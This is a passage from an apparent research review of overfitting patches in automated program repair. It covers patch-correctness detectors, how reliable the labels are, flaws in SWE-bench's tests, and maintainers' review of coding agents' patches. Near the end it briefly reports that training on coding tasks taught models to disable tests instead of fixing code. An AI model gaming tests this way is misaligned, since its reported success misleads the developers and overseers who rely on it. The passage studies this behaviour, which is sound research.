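| Graph that also shows the order of execution and the flow of data | 83.7% |

The graph did best, but it beat the hand-made features by only about three percentage points. The best model in the top row used word frequencies, which don't capture the order in which statements run. If the data set is the same, some of that model's success may come from differences in vocabulary between developers and repair tools.

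Combining token sequences with hand-made features improved the scores by 13.6 per cent on average, but adding the tree as well lowered them by 3.3 per cent.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

No description of the code is enough to judge a patch when its correctness depends on what the developers want. If the shop decided to accept orders for goods it did not yet have, deleting the stock check would be correct, even though the patch would be identical to the overfitting one. A detector that uses only the code has to classify both patches the same way.

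LLM4PatchCorrect therefore gives a language model more information. In *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used StarCoder-7B, a model trained on code, without training it further. The prompt contains the patch, a description of the fault, the failing tests, a record of the faulty program's execution and test coverage figures. It also includes labelled patches from other repair tools, chosen for their similarity to the new one. The detector returns whichever label the model is more likely to produce next, "correct" or "overfitting".

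Zhou and colleagues designed LLM4PatchCorrect to detect overfitting patches from a new repair tool. The usual tests of a classifier include some of a tool's patches in the training set, so a user with a new tool would first have to label many patches by hand. The team gave LLM4PatchCorrect no labelled patches from the tool under test, and its accuracy averaged 84.4 per cent on 1,179 patches from 22 tools.

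A simpler prompt did much worse. Zhang, Shang and colleagues showed GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, only the faulty and patched code, and its accuracy was 62 per cent. It caught 95 per cent of the overfitting patches but also flagged most of the correct ones. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model is old and the prompt defined its labels backwards. The prompt asked for a value called "is_overfitting" but told the model to set it to 0 if the patch was overfitting and 1 if it was a genuine fix.

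LLM4PatchCorrect still relies on a new tool's patches resembling those of older tools. In the benchmark by Williams and colleagues, it was less reliable on RepairLLaMA's patches than on patches from ten older tools.

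## Whether detectors help, and who decides that a patch is correct

A detector is worth running if it gets a developer to a correct patch with less reading. It can't save much reading when there are few plausible patches, which is usually the case. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, ran ten repair tools on faults from Defects4J. The median number of plausible patches per tool and fault was two, so a developer could usually read them all. They concluded that overfitting may be a smaller practical problem than researchers had thought. This conclusion concerns reading effort and assumes that the developer will recognise a correct patch.

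Petke and colleagues proposed comparing every detector with random selection, in which the developer reads the plausible patches in random order. If a fault has N plausible patches, K of them correct, and the developer reads n, the chance of meeting at least one correct patch is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong patches. Suppose there are six patches, two of them correct, and the developer reads two. There are C(6, 2) = 15 possible pairs, and C(4, 2) = 6 of them contain only wrong patches, so the chance is 1 − 6/15, or 60 per cent. Reading a third patch raises it to 80 per cent and a fourth to 93 per cent. A fifth makes it certain, because only four patches are wrong.

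### Five detectors against random selection

Williams and colleagues used this baseline to test six detectors. Earlier collections often combined patches from tools with different time limits, or added developers' patches, so their mix of correct and wrong patches did not match what a developer would see in practice. Williams and colleagues therefore used two collections in which every tool had the same time limit and computing environment. One has 819 patches from ten older tools, 129 of them correct, and the other has 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, 63 of them correct.

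One detector, MIPI, crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches, so the comparison covers the other five detectors. For each fault, Williams and colleagues counted how many patches a developer would have to read to find a correct one. With random selection, this is the number that gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which is five in the example above. With a detector, it is the number of wrong patches that the detector accepts, plus one. If a detector rejects every correct patch for a fault, it is counted as worse than random selection.

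The older tools produced a correct patch for 45 faults. Random selection did at least as well as the naturalness detector for 32 of them (71 per cent) and at least as well as FixCheck for 43 (96 per cent). The other three detectors fell in between. The reported range of 71 to 96 per cent is a share of faults rather than patches, and it includes ties. When only patches from each tool's first hour were counted, the range was 64 to 97 per cent of 39 faults.

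For 16 of the 45 faults, every plausible patch was correct, so a detector could not improve the results and might worsen them. The table covers the other 29.

| Detector | Fewer patches to read than with random selection | Same number | More | Rejected every correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 13 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 11 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Invalidator | 8 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
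| BERT classifier | 7 | 1 | 2 | 19 |
| FixCheck | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Random selection did at least as well as the detectors on 55 to 93 per cent of these faults, depending on which detector was used. That is still a poor result for the detectors, but it is less one-sided than the headline figure.

This way of counting also penalizes detectors that accept many patches, because it assumes that the developer reads every accepted wrong patch before reaching a correct one. One fault in a mathematics library had 9 correct patches and 73 wrong ones. A detector that accepted all 82 would score 74 (the 73 wrong patches plus the first correct one), against 23 for random selection, even though reading all 82 in random order is the same as random selection. Invalidator scored 74 on this fault. In nine of its twelve losses it had accepted every wrong patch, so it probably saved the developer no work but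 did little harm.

### Losing correct patches or keeping wrong ones

The detectors differed mainly in which mistake they made. On the older tools' patches, Invalidator kept 92 per cent of the correct ones but caught only 35 per cent of the overfitting ones. LLM4PatchCorrect kept 45 per cent of the correct patches and caught 87 per cent of the overfitting ones. Before filtering, 16 per cent of the patches were correct, compared with 21 per cent of those Invalidator accepted and 40 per cent of those LLM4PatchCorrect accepted.

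Invalidator and LLM4PatchCorrect both did worse on RepairLLaMA's patches. Invalidator kept 89 per cent of the correct patches and caught 12 per cent of the overfitting ones, while LLM4PatchCorrect kept 37 per cent and caught 77 per cent.

LLM4PatchCorrect filtered patches better, but for 21 of the 45 faults it rejected every correct patch, so the developer would have to go through the rejected patches or write a fix by hand. The BERT classifier rejected every correct patch for 29 faults, and Invalidator did so for only one.

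However, Invalidator's record is less useful than it looks. Nafis (2026) points out in *Decided or Open?* that Invalidator needs the developers' fix, which doesn't exist while a fault is still open. Williams and colleagues had meant to leave out detectors that need this fix. Invalidator also took about three minutes per patch, compared with eight seconds for LLM4PatchCorrect.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining detectors that run the program, such as Invalidator and FixCheck, with detectors that learn from labelled patches, but their own results give some reason to doubt that this would help. Nearly every correct patch that the learning-based detectors accepted was also accepted by a detector that runs the program, and the learning-based detectors caught most of the wrong patches that the detectors that run the program caught. Accepting only patches that both kinds accept would therefore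 give roughly the same result as using the learning-based detectors alone, and accepting patches that either kind accepts would give roughly the same result as using only the detectors that run the program. A combination might be more useful for deciding which patches to read first, starting with those that both kinds accept.

### Patches unlike those a detector has seen

A detector's published scores can also depend on which tools generated the patches. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Attention* (2022) with PraPR, a Java repair tool that edits compiled code. PraPR is fast enough to try every patch it can generate, whereas most tools stop at the first plausible one. It produced 1,988 plausible patches for Defects4J faults, of which only 83 were correct.

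ODS, the classifier with 202 hand-chosen features, did much worse on PraPR's patches than on an earlier collection of 902 patches from 21 other tools. Both sets of patches are for bugs in the same version of Defects4J.

| ODS | Earlier collection | PraPR's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches kept | 73% | 30% |
| Overfitting patches caught | 95% | 82% |
| Accepted patches that were correct | 84% | 6% |

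The fall in the last row has two causes. A much smaller share of PraPR's patches are correct, so even if ODS had made mistakes at its old rates, only about a third of the patches it accepted would have been correct. ODS also made more mistakes, which explains the rest of the fall. Yang and colleagues explain that PraPR often replaces one variable, constant or method with another of the same type, which leaves most of the 202 features unchanged. ODS also rejected about 44 per cent of the developers' own patches.

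The evidence against the BERT classifier is weaker. On PraPR's patches for the older Defects4J faults, it kept 64 per cent of the correct patches and caught 78 per cent of the wrong ones, which is no worse than in its original test. On faults added in a newer version of Defects4J, it caught only 66 per cent of the wrong patches.

Measures of similarity to the original code also did badly. Among PraPR's patches, the correct ones were no more similar to the original code than the wrong ones. One reason is that patches that do the same thing can have very different similarity scores. Changing the condition of an `if` statement to "false" has the same effect as deleting the whole block, but only the first patch looks almost identical to the original.

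Opad, which looks for crashes that a patch introduces, performed more consistently than ODS on new patches. With EvoSuite's tests, it caught 14 per cent of the wrong patches in the earlier collection and 14 per cent of PraPR's, and it rejected almost no correct ones. With Randoop's tests, it caught more of PraPR's wrong patches but rejected 18 per cent of the correct ones. It missed most of the wrong patches in both collections.

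A detector that performs steadily on tools' patches may not do so on developers' patches, which tend to be more complicated. Opad wrongly rejected 14 per cent of developers' patches with one test generator and 21 per cent with the other. PATCH-SIM, which measures how much a patch changes the program's execution, rejected 65 of 175, or 37 per cent, though its creators had reported 8 per cent on a similar set. Yang and colleagues attribute the rejections to extensive changes in control flow, but that does not explain why PATCH-SIM's two results differ so much. These false alarms may matter more as repair tools start to produce longer patches.

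### Many patches, or few reviewers

Detectors might still help when a fault has dozens of plausible patches, because random selection then takes a long time. The fault-by-fault results from Williams and colleagues give this idea some support. Nine of the 29 faults in the first table had at least 20 patches. The naturalness detector beat random selection on six of these nine, but on only seven of the other 20. Invalidator beat it on five of the nine and three of the other 20. The other three detectors did no better on the faults with many patches than on the rest.

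For each of the nine faults, at least one detector beat random selection, sometimes by a wide margin. One fault had a single correct patch among 48, and Invalidator accepted only that patch, while a developer choosing at random would have had to check 46 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But the detector that beat random selection was not always the same one, and a developer could not have known in advance which to trust. On the fault with 100 patches, the naturalness detector accepted 95 of the 97 wrong ones. Nine faults are also too few to settle whether detectors help.

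Yang and colleagues measured how early a correct patch appears when a method ranks them all, which is closer to what a developer with many patches needs. PraPR produced an average of 9.6 patches for each fault with both correct and wrong patches. Ranked by naturalness, the first correct patch came at position 4.1 on average. In random order it would have come at 5.3 or earlier, since the expected position is (N + 1)/(K + 1) for N patches of which K are correct. Ranked by similarity to the original code, it came between 6.3 and 7.2, which is worse than random. Ranking by naturalness therefore saved a developer from checking about one patch at most, and it never discards a correct patch.

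Language models can easily generate many candidate patches, but ranking them by naturalness may work less well, because the wrong ones tend to look natural too.

A strict detector makes more sense when reviewers are scarce. A team that would otherwise fix the fault by hand loses little when LLM4PatchCorrect discards a correct patch. For the older tools, the patches it accepts are more than twice as likely to be correct as the unfiltered ones. For RepairLLaMA, the gain was smaller, from 37 to 49 per cent correct. Even in the better of these two results, half of the accepted patches were wrong, so the detector cannot replace the reviewer.

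### Where developers disagree

All these scores rely on labels of "correct" and "overfitting" that somebody had to assign. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers saw each patch beside the original developers' fix, along with the source code and the failing tests. They were asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent, meaning that they make the program behave the same way, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

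All five raters agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62 per cent), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. On another 37, at least one rater didn't know and the rest agreed. A majority chose the same label for 187 patches.

Developers disagreed more often about correct patches than about wrong ones. At least one developer dissented on 12 of the 35 patches that the majority called correct, but on only 20 of the 152 that the majority called wrong. This is to be expected, because a developer can reject a patch after finding one difference but must be satisfied that there are none before accepting it.

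Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to the majority's. One of the other three had noticed a small difference between the patches that others might have ignored.

Researchers who build repair tools usually label the patches themselves. In this study, their labels matched the 35 developers' majority for 89 per cent of the patches. The two groups gave opposite answers on twelve patches, and for ten of those the researchers called the patch correct while the majority called it wrong.

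Generated tests missed about two thirds of the wrong patches but flagged none that the majority considered correct. DiffTGen exposed 27 of the 152 wrong patches and Randoop exposed 31. Together they exposed 51 different patches, including one that researchers had labelled correct and three that they had been unable to decide on. Ye and colleagues caught a much larger share, but they used many more tests and a different set of patches.

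None of the 35 developers worked on the programs, unlike the maintainers who review coding agents' patches in the studies in the next section. The question was also not about whether a patch met the users' needs, so a valid fix should get the answer "no" if it behaves differently from the original fix.

The rule for judging patches can affect the verdict as much as the choice of reviewers. Nafis and a second reviewer counted a patch as correct only if it behaved like the developers' fix on every input that could reach the repaired code. They agreed with each other on all 104 patches they reviewed, but they rejected 13 of 30 patches that earlier reviewers had accepted, in several cases only because the wording of an error message or the order of an arithmetic calculation differed. Wu and colleagues recommend publishing the rule and the disagreements, and keeping a separate category for uncertain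 patches.

### Why more tests may not settle a comparison

A patch that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes all the tests may still be wrong unless they cover every possible input. Nafis shows that this limits how much testing can reveal about which of two repair methods is better.

Suppose two methods, A and B, each choose one patch for each of four faults:

| Fault | A's patch | B's patch |
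|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical to the developers' fix | failed a test |
| 2 | same patch as B's | same patch as A's |
| 3 | patch *a*: passed, never reviewed | failed a test |
| 4 | failed a test | patch *b*: passed, never reviewed |

Let *a* be 1 if patch *a* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for *b*. Fault 2 adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference between the success rates is

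A − B = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 4

The difference is 50 percentage points if only *a* is correct, and zero if only *b* is. The existing labels therefore don't show whether A is better or the two are tied.

A new test helps only if it shows that patch *b* is wrong. The difference is then at least 25 points whether or not *a* is correct, and A wins. If the test shows that *a* is wrong, the difference is still between zero and 25 points, so a tie remains possible.

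Excluding fault 1, the difference is (*a* − *b*)/3. Tests can only show that a patch is wrong, which sets *a* or *b* to 0. Setting *b* to 0 isn't enough for A to win, because *a* may also be 0, and then the methods are tied. Someone has to establish that A's patch is correct, for example by reviewing it, and no number of passed tests will do this.

The same reasoning works for any number of faults. Tests can narrow the range of possible differences towards the value we would get if every unlabelled patch were wrong, but they cannot change that value. If it is zero, testing alone cannot determine a winner.

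Nafis applied this to 55,466 patches in the archive that RepairLLaMA's developers had published. Only 3.9 per cent had no label, yet 4 of 16 comparisons between one patch-selection method and its competitors were undecided. Those four were with its closest competitors. Treating every unlabelled patch as wrong, as researchers often do, would have given the method three wins that the labels did not support. For one comparison, the value was exactly zero, and 34.7 hours of testing did not settle it.

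### Correct patches recorded as failures

A 0.8-hour re-run settled that comparison. It covered patches that the archive had recorded as failures even though they were equivalent to the developers' fix. A failed test refutes a patch only if the failure is real, and Nafis found a quick way to check this. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, apart from spaces and comments. If the whole fix lies inside the code that the model replaced, such a copy must pass, so a recorded failure points to a problem in the test harness or its environment.

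The archive contained copies of the fixes for 51 Defects4J faults from both GPT-4 and the RepairLLaMA model. It recorded 33.5 per cent of GPT-4's copies as failing, compared with 2.5 per cent of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's failures were recorded as compilation errors, although its other patches for the same faults usually compiled. Nafis re-ran 80 copies that the archive had recorded as failing, including some that differed from the fix only in details such as local names. Of the 71 that gave a clear result, 68 passed.

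Nafis also re-ran 160 other failures from the models with the least reliable records, and 147 of the 152 with a clear result failed again, which suggests that most failures in the archive are real. But errors that affect one model much more than another can distort a comparison between them, and reviewers never see correct patches that are wrongly recorded as failures.

The labels for RepairLLaMA's patches in the benchmark by Williams and colleagues had a different problem. About three quarters of the overfitting labels were given to patches that nobody had reviewed, because reviewers stopped once they found a correct patch for the same fault. When Nafis treated these 79 labels as unknown, the remaining labels could not establish which of any two detectors was more accurate. Random selection still does at least as well as each detector for at least 86 per cent of the faults with a correct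 patch, whatever the missing labels turn out to be.

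## Overfitting in patches written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. GenProg and SemFix need a failing test to start, but an agent usually starts from an issue, a description of a fault or missing feature in ordinary language. Often no test reproduces the fault yet, so the agent writes its own.

### From an issue to an accepted patch

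*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how a repair agent usually works. The agent reads the issue, looks for the relevant code, edits it, runs some tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. It stops when it submits a patch or runs out of budget. In the paper's experiments with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, a run averaged about 30 model responses and six and a half minutes. Other systems, such as Agentless, follow fixed steps. Agentless generates up to 40 candidate patches and a test meant to reproduce the issue, then uses the test to help choose among the patches.

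Most comparisons of agents have used SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed change to a project, that resolved a real issue. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the change. SWE-bench then runs two groups of tests on the patched program:

- tests that fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, which must start to pass
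- tests that pass both before and after the developers' fix, which must keep passing

For the stock check, a test that orders 10 items from a stock of 10 would belong to the first group, and a test that orders 3 from a stock of 10 would belong to the second. SWE-bench counts an issue as resolved only if every test passes. Most of the research below uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers screened out unclear issues and unfair tests.

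The agent never sees these tests, so it can't keep changing its patch until they pass, as GenProg does. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that findings about earlier repair tools may therefore not apply to agents. A wrong patch that passes the tests still overfits, but the agent is more likely to have misread the issue or overlooked a case than to have fitted its code to the tests.

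### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' fixes

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the pull request. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8 per cent) failed at least one test that the developers' version passes. One of these patches made Django, a web framework, save session data in an older format, but Django's existing code for reading that format could not decode the result.

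Their tool PatchDiff then looked for differences that the developers' tests had missed. It works as follows:

1. PatchDiff finds functions that the developers' tests call directly and that contain or lead to the changed code. It keeps up to ten, preferring those closest to the change.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches, the relevant code and examples of how existing tests reach it. The model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
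3. If a test fails with both patches, the model tries to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 per cent), and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues were able to try two general-purpose test generators on 133 patches. The generators found no differences and failed to produce any tests for most of these patches, while PatchDiff found differences for 56.

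Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the incorrect patches broke something unrelated to the issue. One SymPy patch, for example, switched off a validity check. Another six fixed the issue only partly. For example, a setting in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, was supposed to accept fractions between 0 and 1, but some of them still caused an error after the patch. Three patches made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and two contained plain coding mistakes.

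In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change that the agent made and the developers did not. In only four did it come from a change that the agent left out. Extra changes also accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. GenProg's wrong patches, by contrast, mostly deleted code.

The 51 undecided cases show that an issue can leave out part of what the program should do. In one, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. One agent's patch stopped the crash, but a reloaded figure lost its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The developers' patch kept the canvas available. The issue did not say that a reloaded figure should keep its canvas, so it gives no grounds for calling the agent's patch wrong.

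To estimate the overall error rate, Wang and colleagues assumed that the 77 patches were typical of the 260, in which case about 74 of the 260 would be incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the developers' other tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11 per cent of the 877. Counting these as failures lowers the agents' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The abstract gives 6.2 points, as does *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), but 6.4 is consistent with the counts.

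The 11 per cent figure is based on counting every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31 per cent. Some of the patches for which PatchDiff found no difference may be wrong too.

### Adding tests to the benchmark

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and applied them to far more patches. GPT-5 wrote new tests for each task from the issue and the developers' fix, then added tests for nearby code that the first ones did not reach. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests. When one of these patches passed the new tests too, GPT-5 used it to write further tests that would reject it.

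The 30 highest-ranked agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 per cent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which put it in fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to add tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of known errors depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested.

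The deliberately wrong patches helped more than the extra coverage did. GPT-5's first tests rejected at least one patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code the first ones had missed raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at the wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can execute a faulty line without checking the result, as happened with the weak libtiff tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They found faulty logic in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed other cases.

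On 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests wrongly required details specific to the developers' fix, so a valid alternative could fail. Yu, Cao and colleagues revised or removed those checks before counting rejections. These 53 tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected patches, about twice their proportional share, and some of the revised tests may still be too strict. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches.

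### Tests that reject valid patches

The benchmark's original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

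The most common flaw, found in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for Pylint, a code checker, to show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A patch that does the same job but gives the function another name fails, even though the issue doesn't mention that name.

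In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them but tests all three, so an agent can fully fix the described issue and still fail.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are especially likely. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI did not audit the rest.

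A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Such contamination inflates scores, but Wu and colleagues stress that it is a different problem from overfitting. A model that reproduces the developers' fix from memory has written a correct patch, but its success is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar fault.

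OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

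This time the flaws included weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the tasks according to the engineers and 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. Yu, Cao and colleagues suggest that weak tests are more widespread. Their stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The difference is probably due in part to method, because OpenAI's reviewers saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, whereas Yu, Cao and colleagues searched every task in their sample for incorrect patches that passed the tests.

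### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that relies on a test it has written may repeat the same misunderstanding in the test and the patch.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how far tests generated from an issue can be trusted. It used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, Agentless produced a patch and a second system produced a test from the issue. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one, for up to 15 rounds. The benchmark's own tests were held out for evaluation.

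| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed after revision, including those above | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the held-out tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the held-out tests. One of these failures involved how Django displays stored JSON, a common data format. The generated test checked only that a simple value appeared in JSON notation. The revised patch passed, but it showed the placeholder for an empty field instead of the value when the value could not be written as JSON.

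The higher failure rate after revision does not necessarily mean that revision made the patches worse. Claude revised only the patches that had failed at first, and those tasks were probably harder. Revision also produced eight patches that passed all the tests. But one of the eight had already passed the held-out tests before revision, and two other patches that had passed them no longer did, so the net gain was five.

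Ahmed and colleagues hid the generated test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer revised patches passed the test, but 13 of Claude's 18 were still wrong. They also showed the models the benchmark's own tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed these, 5.8 per cent of Claude's and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's broke existing behaviour that other tests covered. Even a good test for the fault therefore needs regression tests alongside it.

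Both models are now old. Xu and Wu studied a much newer one, gpt-5.6-sol, and asked whether the tests an agent runs have anything to do with the fault. They recorded each check the model ran after its first edit, across 643 attempts at 110 tasks, and repeated it on the faulty program, the agent's version at that point and the developers' fix. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed for the agent and gave usable results on the other versions. The examples apply the same categories to the stock check.

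| Faulty program | Agent's version | Developers' fix | Checks | Example from the stock check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | passes | 1,007 | An order of 10 from 10 goes through |
| fails | passes | fails | 370 | An order of 11 from 10 goes through, after the agent deletes the check |
| passes | passes | passes | 1,141 | An order of 3 from 10 goes through |
| passes | passes | fails | 30 | The program rejects an order of 4 from 4, after the agent makes an exception for 10 |

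The checks in the last two rows, 46.0 per cent of the total, would have passed without any patch. Those in the third row can still show that the patch has not broken something, but passing them is not evidence that it has removed the fault.

Most runs included at least one check that failed on the faulty program. But in 23.8 per cent of the runs where Xu and Wu did not intervene, the only passing checks the agent saw before submitting its patch would also have passed on the faulty program. This figure may understate the problem, because Xu and Wu count the kind of check in the second row as evidence about the fault. As the example shows, a wrong patch can pass such a check. A valid patch can also fail one, which is a risk for anyone who reuses agents' tests to judge other patches.

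Xu and Wu then told the agent when a passing check also passed on the faulty program. The share of runs without relevant evidence fell to 13.6 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent when the agent received only a general reminder to consider whether its checks addressed the issue. But the feedback had no detectable effect on repair. Agents resolved 65.9 per cent of the tasks with no message, 66.0 per cent with the reminder and 66.8 per cent with the feedback.

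One possible explanation is that many of the patches were already right and the agent just found better evidence for them. Another is that an incomplete fix can pass a test that detects the fault. In a smaller trial with a second model, the reminder alone worked about as well as the feedback, so the benefit of the extra information may depend on the model.

### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project, look at more than test results. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches written by AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and decided whether to merge it or ask for changes.

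The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 per cent. To allow for this strictness, the analysis divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34 per cent of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the merge rates were still on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

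Those 24 points do not measure overfitting alone. The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: failing to resolve the issue properly, breaking other code, and poor code quality, such as needlessly long code or a style that did not match the project's. Patches rejected for the first two reasons overfit, if the maintainers were right. But a badly written patch can still behave correctly on every input, in which case it does not overfit. The 24 points therefore can't be compared directly with the 6.4 points that Wang and colleagues attribute to incorrect patches.

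Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. The overall merge rate seemed to improve more slowly than the test score, but this trend was weak and no longer statistically significant when only the best model at each time was included.

The review was also harder on the agents than real work would be. A human contributor can revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, but each model had a single attempt. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use, and the sample of four people and three projects was small.

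The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of the 27 issues covered. OpenAI's much higher figure is compatible with this because its audit deliberately chose tasks that a model kept failing.

### Benchmarks in late 2026

FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to avoid both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting patches. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the conditions for merging a patch. Each maintainer tries to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, to find tests that are too weak, and then with a valid solution unlike the intended one, to find tests that are too strict. During grading, a language model can adapt the tests to superficial choices such as function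 names, so a patch like the differently named Pylint function need not fail. The tests that the agent submits must fail on the original code, which rules out the irrelevant checks that Xu and Wu found.

Lu and colleagues, who made FrontierCode, report that it makes 81 per cent fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks. Language models do some of the grading, and they can make mistakes.

A patch scores zero if it fails any condition a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise its score depends on how many weighted criteria it meets, including style. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that an agent also gets zero if it looks up the solution online.

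Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter conditions than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent, down from 54.6, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 per cent, down from 53.3. The scores fell because the benchmark is harder. A rate of overfitting can't be calculated from them, since a patch may lose marks for changing too many files or for code that works but is hard to maintain. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 printed a long warning correctly but failed because it used the new logging function only for the first line.

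It is less clear whether models now write less code that special-cases the tests they can see. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which training on coding tasks taught models to disable tests instead of fixing the code. Yu, Cao and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for passing tests also encourages shallow patches, but their experiment did not examine training. Neither paper compares special-casing across generations of models. The error rates reported for different years don't show whether it has declined, because they come from different tests. The agents also couldn't see most of those tests, so they couldn't have written special cases for them.

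## What a passing patch reveals about the fault

When a patch passes its tests, the pass supports to very different degrees three conclusions a developer may draw: that they know where the fault was, that they know what it was, and that it is gone. A developer can change the right line while misunderstanding what went wrong, or can understand the fault and still repair only one of several places that need it.

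### A check that fired for the wrong reason

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a check that stops users from creating points with imaginary coordinates. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can switch this evaluation off. In issue sympy-22714, a user with evaluation switched off tried to create the point (1, 2), and SymPy rejected it with an error about imaginary coordinates.

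The check uses a function called `im`, which returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation on, `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false in a condition. With evaluation off, `im(1)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so every number looks imaginary to the check. Wang and colleagues, who built PatchDiff, compare the developers' fix with a patch from CodeStory, a coding agent. In simplified form, with `a` as a coordinate:

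```
faulty check:     if a.is_number and im(a): raise the error
CodeStory:        if evaluate and a.is_number and im(a): raise the error
reference patch:  if a.is_number and im(a).is_zero is False: raise the error
```

CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. The developers kept the check and changed it to test whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero, which works whether evaluation is on or off. Both patches pass SWE-bench's tests, but PatchDiff distinguished them with a test that tries to create the point (i, 1).

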